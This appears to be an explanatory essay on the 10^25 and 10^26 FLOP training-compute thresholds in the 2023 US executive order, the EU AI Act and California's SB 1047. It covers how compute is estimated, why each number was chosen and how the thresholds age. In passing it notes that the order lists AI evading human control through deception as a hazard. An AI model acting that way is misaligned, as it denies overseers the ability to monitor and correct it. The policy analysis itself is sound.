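# How the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds of 2023 have aged

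## Training compute and the ways a fixed threshold can go out of date

A training compute threshold is a legal cut-off that singles out AI models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on that December, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Trump revoked the American order when he took office in 2025, but by then legislators in California had used the same number in a bill of their own. Both numbers date from when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the largest known model, and chips, training methods and models have all changed a great deal since.

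Both thresholds are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these steps over a model's entire training. It is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, the standard AI chip of GPT-4's day, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, one chip would need about a thousand years to reach the European threshold and ten thousand to reach the American one.

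### Why regulators count operations

Training compute is attractive as a threshold mainly because it tracks what models can do. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and its loss is its average error at this. Researchers who trained many models of different sizes found that loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow together, a pattern known as a scaling law. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on tasks that people care about, though this link is much rougher. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose smaller early versions could hardly add or subtract. The ability then appeared rather abruptly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

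Training compute is even less directly tied to risk, which also depends on who uses a model, for what, and how well prepared everyone else is. Heim and Koessler therefore call it a very crude proxy for risk. They still defend it as a first filter, an easy way to identify which models deserve a closer look, with safeguards chosen based on the findings.

Training compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its main title and one author with the earlier paper. They think most developers would know one to three weeks before the main run that a model was going to exceed a threshold. A benchmark score, by contrast, can't be measured until there is a model to test. Outsiders can also check the compute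 figure, at least roughly, because the company that rents out the chips knows how many ran and for how long without seeing the model's design or data.

Training compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. They used an optimistic rental price and counted only the chips for the final run, so the true costs are higher, but even these sums are more than university groups and most start-ups can afford. A developer also can't easily avoid the threshold by using less compute, because that produces a worse model as long as the methods stay the same.

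### Two ways to estimate training compute

One way starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. To process one token, a computer performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The calculation counts only active parameters because many models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a few of their subnetworks and leave the rest idle.

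Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a dense model, one in which every parameter is active for every token, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but Erben and colleagues found that this omission makes little difference here. Their detailed count is 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent more than the formula gives. They guess that fine-tuning after the main run added roughly 1 per cent.

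The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for one another. Epoch AI is a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, and its method notes, *Estimation*, give 30 to 50 per cent as the typical utilisation for large runs.

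Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the number of chips and the length of the run. The inputs come from secondhand reports. Erben and colleagues cite a report of about 25,000 A100 chips, and Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives a duration of 90 to 100 days. At peak speed, 25,000 A100s would perform between 6.1 and 6.7 × 10^25 operations in that time, so the estimate implies a utilisation of about a third, which is not unusual.

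Where developers disclose enough to use both methods of estimating training compute, the results differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, according to Erben and colleagues. Developers can make more accurate estimates, and under its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) accepts any method that is accurate to within 30 per cent. Outsiders often have much less information. When a company discloses nothing useful, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, and by its own checks, these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In mid-2025, Epoch AI believed that 22 models were under 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out that they exceeded it.

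Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of its "Speculative" class, for which the 90 per cent confidence interval extends by a factor of 31 in each direction. Taken literally, that interval runs from below 10^24 to above 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-4 could be on either side of either threshold. The interval is probably too wide for GPT-4's compute, because the class reflects whichever is least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, and reports of the chips and the training duration would have to be very wrong to produce an error that large.

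The central estimate puts GPT-4's training compute at about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. Errors of a factor of two are not unusual in this field, and if the estimate is too high by that much, GPT-4 only just reached the European threshold. Its compute would have to be nearly five times the estimate to reach the American one. Llama 3.1 405B also lies between the thresholds, and the published inputs leave little doubt about that.

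### How a fixed number ages

The simplest way for a fixed threshold to go out of date is for developers to buy more and faster chips, until a number that once marked the largest training runs falls somewhere in the middle. Lee calculated in December 2025 that a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolated from the trends of early 2025 to a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. The ranges are wide (103 to 306 for the lower threshold), but even 103 models would be a lot for one regulator to examine. Compute may still track capability well at that point, but too many models are above the threshold, and many of them are no longer close to the most advanced.

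Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that give the same performance for less compute, brings the compute needed for a given capability below a fixed threshold over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of its pace that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At threefold, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years. At sixtyfold, it will reach that level in about seven months. Heim and Koessler call this natural progress and distinguish it from deliberate circumvention. That distinction is fair when assigning blame, but in either case the regulator is left with an equally capable model below the threshold.

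Capability can also come from computation that is not counted in a model's total. The European Commission counts the main training run, fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. It does not count exploratory research, the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, or the training of "parent" models in distillation, a technique in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. A small model can therefore owe much of its ability to a very large training run that is excluded from its total.

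*Beyond Training* (2026) notes that existing thresholds attach duties only to training compute, not to inference, the computation a model uses each time it answers. In the paper's hypothetical example, a capability takes 10^26 training FLOP if the model must answer in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or make many attempts. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but extra inference can clearly make up for some training compute. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through long chains of steps before answering, depend on this extra computation.

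These kinds of ageing can be hard to tell apart in a real model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, although GPT-5 was better at tasks including coding and search. New techniques for post-training, the stage after the main run on text, made this possible. By a rough estimate, they cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by a factor of ten. In an illustrative budget, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now do what had taken $200 million and $2 million before. That reduction is algorithmic progress. But Epoch AI also thought that the whole development of GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than that of GPT-4.5. The European count leaves out exploratory experiments, so a regulator would see only a decrease.

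Advice on which compute to count has dated quickly. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually used about 1 per cent as much compute. A year later Erben and colleagues put post-training at around 20 per cent of the compute budget of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and admitted they would not have expected such a shift twelve months earlier.

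### Two jobs for one number

Whether a threshold should rise or fall as it ages depends on its purpose. One purpose is to identify the largest current models, on the theory that they are the most likely to have abilities nobody has yet seen. Erben and colleagues favour this use and suggest aiming for the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means the threshold has to rise as training runs grow. Legislators could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 models. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could not plan around a threshold that moves by itself, and that the leading companies could influence it through what they chose to disclose.

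A threshold can instead be set to catch every model at a given level of capability, such as being able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. It would apply regardless of whether the model is large by current standards or how many others like it exist. Such a threshold has to fall as methods improve. *The Closing Window* argues for lowering it for this reason, but concedes that governing AI through compute would probably stop being feasible once a single consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

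Lowering the threshold causes problems much sooner than that. Heim and Koessler describe a dilemma in which cheaper training is a reason to lower the threshold, because models below it can now have the capabilities it was meant to catch, and also a reason to raise it, because start-ups and academics with small budgets can now exceed it. They add that the risk from a given capability can change. If defences improve, or if testing shows that models above the threshold are harmless, the threshold may need to come down more slowly than algorithms improve, or not at all.

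Much of the disagreement about whether the 2023 thresholds have failed comes from confusing two purposes, covering every model above a given capability and identifying the frontier. Suppose a developer matches GPT-4 with a model trained on 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the European threshold is meant to cover every model as capable as GPT-4, it should have covered this one. If it is meant to identify the frontier, missing this model doesn't matter, and the concern is how many unremarkable models exceed 10^25 FLOP.

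Raising or lowering the threshold does little to address computation that isn't counted. Erben and colleagues consider what would happen if developers stopped training larger base models and kept improving old ones through post-training that uses little compute. Capabilities could advance a long way while the compute totals barely changed, and a threshold low enough to cover the improved models would also cover many ordinary ones. A regulator would have to change what it counts or use a second test alongside compute. Heim and Koessler suggest capability evaluations or the number of users, neither of which is available before a model exists. The AI Act allows such a test, since the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP.

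## Why the United States chose 10^26 and the European Union 10^25 in 2023

### An example in an appendix

The figure of 10^26 was circulating before either government chose a threshold. In July 2023, three months before the executive order, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable AI models, a duty on developers to register and report, and possibly a licensing system. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed everything in it, according to a note on the first page. The paper defined "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks.

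Such a law would apply during development, so a developer would need to know before training whether it covered a planned model. "Frontier AI Regulation" identified no rigorous way to tell in advance which models would turn out to be dangerous, and no general-purpose model that was yet dangerous in this sense. Its appendix on legal definitions therefore lists options without recommending any. One option was to assume that any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP, might have dangerous capabilities.

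They liked this test because it is simple and objective, and because a developer can apply it to a training plan. Compute is also expensive, so a company that exceeds the threshold can probably afford to comply with the rules. A footnote puts the cost of 10^26 FLOP at close to $100 million or more for the computing alone. In the appendix, they also suggest possibly exempting all models below 10^26 FLOP, so that small companies and academics could be certain the rules did not apply to them. Exempting models below the threshold is a bolder step than examining models above it, because examining a harmless model only wastes some effort, while an exemption is safe only if the exempt models have, in their words, "no reasonable probability" of dangerous capabilities.

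They also noted that their example threshold would become less reliable, because algorithmic progress makes it more likely every year that a model below it is dangerous. They suggested lowering the threshold over time with a formula based on how well new models did on standard benchmarks, much as American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. For instance, if a benchmark score that took 10^26 FLOP one year took half as much the next, the threshold might halve as well. The paper doesn't work out a formula. It also points to a gap that no formula would close: someone could take an open-weight model trained below the threshold and train it further until the total exceeded it. They thought that minimal rules on releasing models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold might help.

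Another option in the appendix would have raised the threshold. Regulators could identify the most capable models that testing had shown to be safe, and regulate only models likely to outperform them. The set of regulated models would then shrink as regulators learned more. It is hard to predict which models will outperform a known safe one, because a model trained with less compute may use a better algorithm or better data.

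That summer, two Washington think tanks, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security, held workshops on how to define frontier AI, with staff from Microsoft and OpenAI as technical contributors. Helen Toner, who was then also on OpenAI's board, and Timothy Fist summarized their takeaways. They noticed that people used "frontier" both for models at the current cutting edge and for any model above a certain level of risk, and thought the cutting edge was the more practical target. They thought compute could help define it but was unlikely to be enough over the longer term, partly because strict rules would give developers a reason to find ways of counting compute that avoided them. They compared this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. They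 judged that reporting requirements, which would let the government see what developers were building, were ready to implement, while most stricter rules were not.

### What the executive order required

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. Companies had to tell the government about any training under way or planned, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected the training and the weights against theft and tampering. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what they had done to improve those results. The government's standards agency, NIST, was to write guidance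 on such tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on real or virtual events, and a model's potential to replicate itself.

This was little more than a duty to inform. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president influence private industry for national defence, and it set no safety standard that a model had to meet. Toner told Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, that it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed its tests.

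The order defines a dual-use foundation model partly by its form. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, its training data are broad, and it is useful in many contexts. The rest of the definition concerns danger. The model must perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

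- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from reaching these capabilities.

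These three hazards closely match three of the four examples of dangerous capabilities in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The order leaves out the fourth, highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals. The two texts describe the evasion of human control in nearly identical words. The drafters had probably read the paper or talked to the people who wrote it, though the order does not credit anyone.

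A developer could not easily tell from this definition whether a planned model would qualify. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until Commerce did so, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Counting integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, presumably prevented developers from avoiding the requirement by changing the number format.

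Read literally, this interim rule required reporting for every model above 10^26 FLOP, even if nobody had reason to think it dangerous, and exempted models below that threshold even if they could do everything on the list of hazards.

Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, had a separate threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order does not explain this either. The likely reason is that specialised biological models are far smaller than general language models, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them all, even though biological weapons were part of the first hazard on the list. Anderljung and colleagues had left narrow models out of their definition and suggested more targeted rules for them. Toner and Fist had called narrow models an open question and said that more advanced versions of models like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures,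 could pose serious risks.

The order also required owners of computing clusters to report them if their theoretical peak speed reached 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, or in about five weeks at the one-third utilisation implied by the estimates for GPT-4. The 25,000 chips that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 had a combined peak speed of about 7.8 × 10^18 operations per second, a thirteenth of the threshold. The cluster threshold was therefore even further above what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 than the model threshold was.

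### Why 10^26

The order doesn't explain the number, so the best evidence is what officials told people at the time. A senior administration official quoted by CIO Dive understood that the threshold would "not catch any system currently on the market" and called it a forward-looking measure for the next generation of models. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who attended a briefing before the order's release, told Henshall he recalled an official saying that the threshold was meant to leave out current models but would probably include the next generation of state-of-the-art ones. The two accounts agree with each other and with the compute figures, but they may come from the same briefing, or even the same official, so they are not necessarily independent.

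GPT-4, then the most capable model available to the public, had taken about a fifth of 10^26 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Henshall also cites Epoch AI's finding that the training compute of AI models had doubled every six months for the previous decade. At that pace, going from GPT-4's compute to 10^26 FLOP would take about 14 months. Scientific American expected the requirement to apply to the next version of GPT. Earlier models were far below the threshold. *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calculates that GPT-3's training had used about 318 times less compute than the threshold.

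If the drafters of the US order wanted a power of ten above every existing model but below the next generation, 10^26 was the only one that fit. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, and 10^27 was nearly 50 times GPT-4's compute, which at the pace of the previous decade was almost three years away. The figure 10^26 was also already in print. This reasoning is a reconstruction, but it assumes only what the officials said they wanted. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* was therefore only partly fair in calling 10^26 an arbitrary threshold for the short term.

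Officials explained the number by the size of existing models, but the order's definition is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The number is therefore arbitrary in a more important way, because nobody had shown that models acquire such abilities at around 10^26 FLOP rather than at 10^25 or 10^28. Scharre told Henshall that experts didn't know how to define which models were dangerous enough to qualify. The number thus fits one of the two meanings of "frontier" that Toner and Fist had distinguished, and the definition fits the other. A threshold just above the current models is a reasonable place to start looking if none of them is dangerous and the next generation might be, but it stops working once developers can build a dangerous model with less compute.

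Officials seem to have seen the number as provisional. In 2024, KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reported that people who had drafted such rules considered them an imperfect way to separate the best current systems from the next generation. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Henshall that companies might try to reach the same performance with compute below the threshold, particularly if reporting put trade secrets at risk.

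### How compute entered the European negotiations

The European Union reached its threshold less directly than the United States because the AI Act was originally designed to regulate uses of AI rather than models. The Commission's 2021 proposal set strict rules for high-risk applications and hardly any for the developers of underlying models. The member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position in December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and it still centred on high-risk uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that placed duties on the developers of all foundation models.

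The three institutions then had to agree on a common text in closed negotiations known as trilogues. Spain, which negotiated for the governments because it held the Council presidency, circulated a proposal in October. According to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the proposal would have set certain transparency requirements for all foundation models. It would have added rules for "very capable foundation models", identified by compute, and further rules for systems with very large numbers of users. People familiar with the talks told Gulf News that negotiators had provisionally backed extra constraints on the largest systems, on the understanding that start-ups should not be overburdened.

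Industry objected at once. Google (2023) told the negotiators that compute, training data and user numbers were unsuitable as thresholds. It wanted binding rules only for high-risk uses of general-purpose systems, and a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. The European AI Forum, joined by the German company Aleph Alpha and two other AI firms, rejected the Spanish definition because it thought that compute had no real connection with capability, and that a compute threshold would need constant updating and be easy to get around. The claim about capability was wrong, as research on scaling laws had already shown. The statement also treats FLOPS as a speed, and describes it in terms of ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips that developers use for training. The other two objections have held up better, and even supporters of a compute threshold conceded that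 it would need regular updates.

One of those supporters was Guillem Bas of the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation that studies global catastrophic risks. Bas, in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, suggested an initial threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American one. He based it on Epoch AI's estimates, by which about ten models from seven organisations were above that level. He listed nine of them:

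| Model | Developer | Year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 2023 | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 2023 | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| Falcon 180B | TII | 2023 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Minerva | Google | 2022 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | Microsoft and Nvidia | 2021 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
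| Ernie 3.0 Titan | Baidu | 2021 | 1.0 × 10^24 |

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have included none of these models, and one of 10^25 would have included only GPT-4. PaLM 2 is close enough to 10^25 that an ordinary error in the estimate could put it above the threshold.

Bas wanted the lower number as a safety margin. A model that doesn't seem risky on release can improve a lot afterwards, when users find better prompts, connect it to tools, fine-tune it on new data or build software around it that lets it work through longer tasks. He advised against going down to 10^23, which would have covered about twenty more models, including BLOOM, an open-source model whose developers probably could not have afforded to comply.

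He also advised lawmakers to leave the number out of the Act and have the Commission set and revise it. Some trends would push the right number down. According to research he cited, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language performance every 5 to 13 months, and the hardware speed a dollar could buy doubled every two to three years. Another trend would push the number up. Regulators would come to understand existing models and could worry less about them as those models fell behind the state of the art.

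At the slower estimated rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed to match a given model falls about sevenfold in three years, and at the faster rate it falls almost 150-fold. At these rates, a developer in late 2026 could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 by using between 7 × 10^22 and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The negotiators could already see from these estimates that a fixed number would become a less reliable measure of capability.

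### The November dispute and the settlement at 10^25

Before the negotiators could agree on a threshold, they had to overcome opposition to binding rules for models. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported in mid-November that several governments, including those of France and Germany, opposed Spain's tiered approach. Italy joined them, and the three called for codes of conduct instead of detailed regulation. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's commentary, attributed their change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. The Commission responded with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules.

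European companies disagreed about requirements for foundation models. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies these models, surveyed the positions on 1 December. The French developer Mistral AI had complained loudly about the burden of compliance, while an alliance of smaller digital companies wanted requirements, presumably because its members build on other companies' models and need information about them. As a compromise, CRFM proposed basing stricter rules on a model's demonstrated impact on society, measured for example by how many customers, users or applications relied on it. The future AI Office, a new body within the Commission, would set the threshold and could change it quickly. But a model has no customers until its developer releases it, so such a test can't support any duty during training.

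Compute thresholds came into the discussion late. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an article written soon after the deal, reports that negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. Training GPT-3 had used about 300 times the lowest figure, so a threshold of 10^21 would have put many research models and small companies under the strictest rules. A threshold of 10^26, the same as the American one, would have applied to no model then on the market.

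The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft from 6 December, classifies models with "high-impact capabilities" as models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of these models would have to evaluate and test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The exemption for open-source models would not apply. A day later, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a press report that the negotiators had provisionally accepted this arrangement. They reached political agreement on the whole Act on 8 December.

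The European draft defines a floating-point operation in exactly the same words as Biden's executive order. Its drafters therefore very probably consulted the American text and knew they were setting a threshold one tenth as high.

The politics of November probably also favoured 10^25 over a lower threshold. Three large governments opposed binding rules of any kind, and 10^25 covered one American model, or perhaps two, while leaving European companies a lot of room to grow. No European developer appears in Bas's table even at 10^24, but a company like Mistral could expect to pass that level fairly soon. However, none of the accounts of the talks describes such a bargain, and the Commission's stated aims may explain the choice better.

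### The Commission's reasons

At a press briefing three days after the deal, the Commission suggested that the threshold was meant to include the current generation of frontier models, according to Techcom's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. It also claimed that the negotiators had not discussed whether particular models, such as GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, would exceed it. These statements are hard to reconcile, because choosing a threshold to include current frontier models requires some idea of how much compute they used. The Commission may have wanted to avoid naming companies or relying in public on outsiders' estimates of their compute. It left developers to determine whether they exceeded the threshold, and Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act rules* complained that nobody could tell who the extra rules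 were for.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The Act sets an initial threshold of 10^25 FLOP to capture the most advanced models. Only a handful of companies were developing these models, which cost an estimated tens of millions of euros each to train. In another answer, reproduced in Privacy-Web's *Hoe worden AI-modellen voor algemene doeleinden gereguleerd*, the Commission says it assumes that models trained with more compute tend to be more powerful.

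Lawmakers were more cautious in the Act itself. In Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, they describe compute as only one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities, and expect regulators to adjust the threshold and supplement it with benchmarks. Under Article 51, exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption, and a developer can try to show that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The European Commission lists the number of users and access to tools among the grounds for designating a model below the threshold.

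Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. According to a legal analysis by Pinsent Masons, lawmakers considered this feasible because training a general-purpose model takes a lot of planning and developers allocate the compute in advance.

By this account, the two governments had similar reasons for using compute but different ideas about which models to include. The United States wanted to cover only the next generation of models, not those already on the market. The European Union wanted to cover the current leaders, and a threshold of 10^26 would have left its class of "most advanced" models empty. The European Union attached heavier duties to its lower threshold, but those duties included a way to exempt harmless models and, unlike the American ones, would not apply for some time. In December 2023, Stanford CRFM expected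 the Act to take effect in 2025 or 2026. If training compute kept doubling every six months, the largest run would be 16 times as large by the end of 2025, and a threshold chosen to fit the frontier of 2023 would be far behind the frontier when the duties first applied.

The December draft of the EU's AI Act empowered the Commission to amend the threshold in light of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The final Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary, so that it reflects the state of the art. The Act does not specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. Its definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold as training runs grow. But better algorithms can be a reason to lower it, because a developer may build one of the most advanced models with less compute than its rivals.

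*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* raised several of these problems within weeks of the deal. Small models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones, so the threshold would lose its value over time. The article also calls the Act's definitions circular, since the Act defines systemic risks as those specific to high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. OpenAI's account of GPT-4's risks listed disinformation, cybersecurity and weapons proliferation among others, but most of these had already appeared in smaller predecessors. If such risks can come from models well below the frontier, a law that covers only risks specific to the frontier may miss them.

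### Claims that later evidence can test

The reasons that officials and researchers gave for the two numbers depend on four claims about the world, all of which were plausible in 2023:

1. Models below the threshold are unlikely to be dangerous. This matters most for the American number, because the order had no means of adding individual models below it. A model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would count against the claim if it gave non-experts substantial help with weapons, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, or could evade human oversight. The European version is weaker, since the Commission can designate individual models, but it fails if models below 10^25 regularly match the most advanced ones.

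2. Few developers are above the threshold, and those that are can afford the rules. Anderljung and colleagues counted on a cost of around $100 million, and the Commission on tens of millions of euros and a handful of companies. The number of models and developers above each threshold is a fairly direct test, although outsiders often have to estimate their compute.

3. Compute keeps tracking capability. Both thresholds assume that the models with the most training compute are generally the most capable. Algorithmic progress alone doesn't refute this, because the leading developers can use better methods too. But if the best models no longer come from the largest training runs, or if much of their ability comes from computation that the law doesn't count, a threshold will pick out the wrong models at whatever level it is set.

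4. Governments will update the number. The order told the Commerce Department to revise its technical conditions regularly, and the AI Act obliges the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary. The other three claims could all weaken without much harm if regulators responded in time. As of April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the Commission had not committed to an update.

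## California's first bill and the 2024 warnings about fixed numbers

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, attached much heavier duties to the American threshold than Biden's executive order had. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before passing it at the end of August. The final version required a developer to secure a "covered model" against theft, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol before training it. It prohibited the developer from releasing the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and it allowed the state's Attorney General to sue. These duties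 applied only to covered models, and legislators rewrote the definition of that term several times.

### A test of performance gives way to a test of cost

The 16 May version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, as in the executive order. It also covered models trained with enough compute that the developer could reasonably expect them to match or beat a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by the benchmarks that developers commonly use for state-of-the-art models.

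In theory, this clause solved the problem of algorithmic progress. Its reference point was fixed at 2024 performance, so as methods improved, models trained with less compute would match it, and the law would cover them without an amendment. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had proposed a threshold that would fall in step with benchmark results, but they had not worked out a formula. The California clause needed no formula because it compared models directly.

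But there was nothing to compare them with. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. A developer planning a training run in mid-2024 would have had to guess how well its own model and a hypothetical larger one would score, then decide whether the two results were similar. Heim and Koessler discussed a similar measure called effective compute, which is training compute scaled up to account for better algorithms. They advised regulators against using it for the time being because researchers had not agreed on which measure of performance to tie it to, and because a developer can't measure it before training.

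On 5 June, legislators deleted the performance clause and added to the compute test a requirement that the training compute also cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. The bill doesn't give reasons for either change, but a developer could check both remaining conditions against its own budget. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, rejects complaints that the bill was onerous, citing the $100 million condition first.

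At 2024 prices, the two conditions came to nearly the same thing. Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, converted both of the 2023 thresholds into money. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed that a developer would rent Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, at $2 an hour. In an 8-bit number format, the chip has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation it performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. Training runs rarely go to plan, so he multiplied the result by 1.5:

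10^25 FLOP ≈ $10.4 million

10^26 FLOP ≈ $104 million

Heim and Koessler's figures of $7 million and $70 million are the same estimate without the allowance for failures. The estimate also depends on the chip, and for the older A100 Clark got $119 million for 10^26 operations before that allowance.

The cost condition therefore excluded few models at first, but it would have excluded more as computing got cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If $100 million bought 10^26 operations in 2024, it would buy about 2.7 × 10^26 in 2027, and a model would have to exceed the larger figure to be covered. The bill also raised the dollar amount with inflation from 2026. The new condition thus raised the effective threshold every year, whereas the deleted clause would have lowered it. This protected companies with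 small budgets, but the bill could no longer cover a cheaper model that was just as capable.

Clark was more concerned about Europe. Few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent more than $10 million, including, he guessed, the French company Mistral on its Mistral Large model. He predicted that the European Union would have to regulate far more companies and models than it had expected when it drafted the AI Act. His argument considered only the cost of training, and it has held up well. Epoch AI has since projected that around 30 models will exceed even the higher American threshold by the start of 2027.

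### Fine-tuned models and a power that worked in one direction

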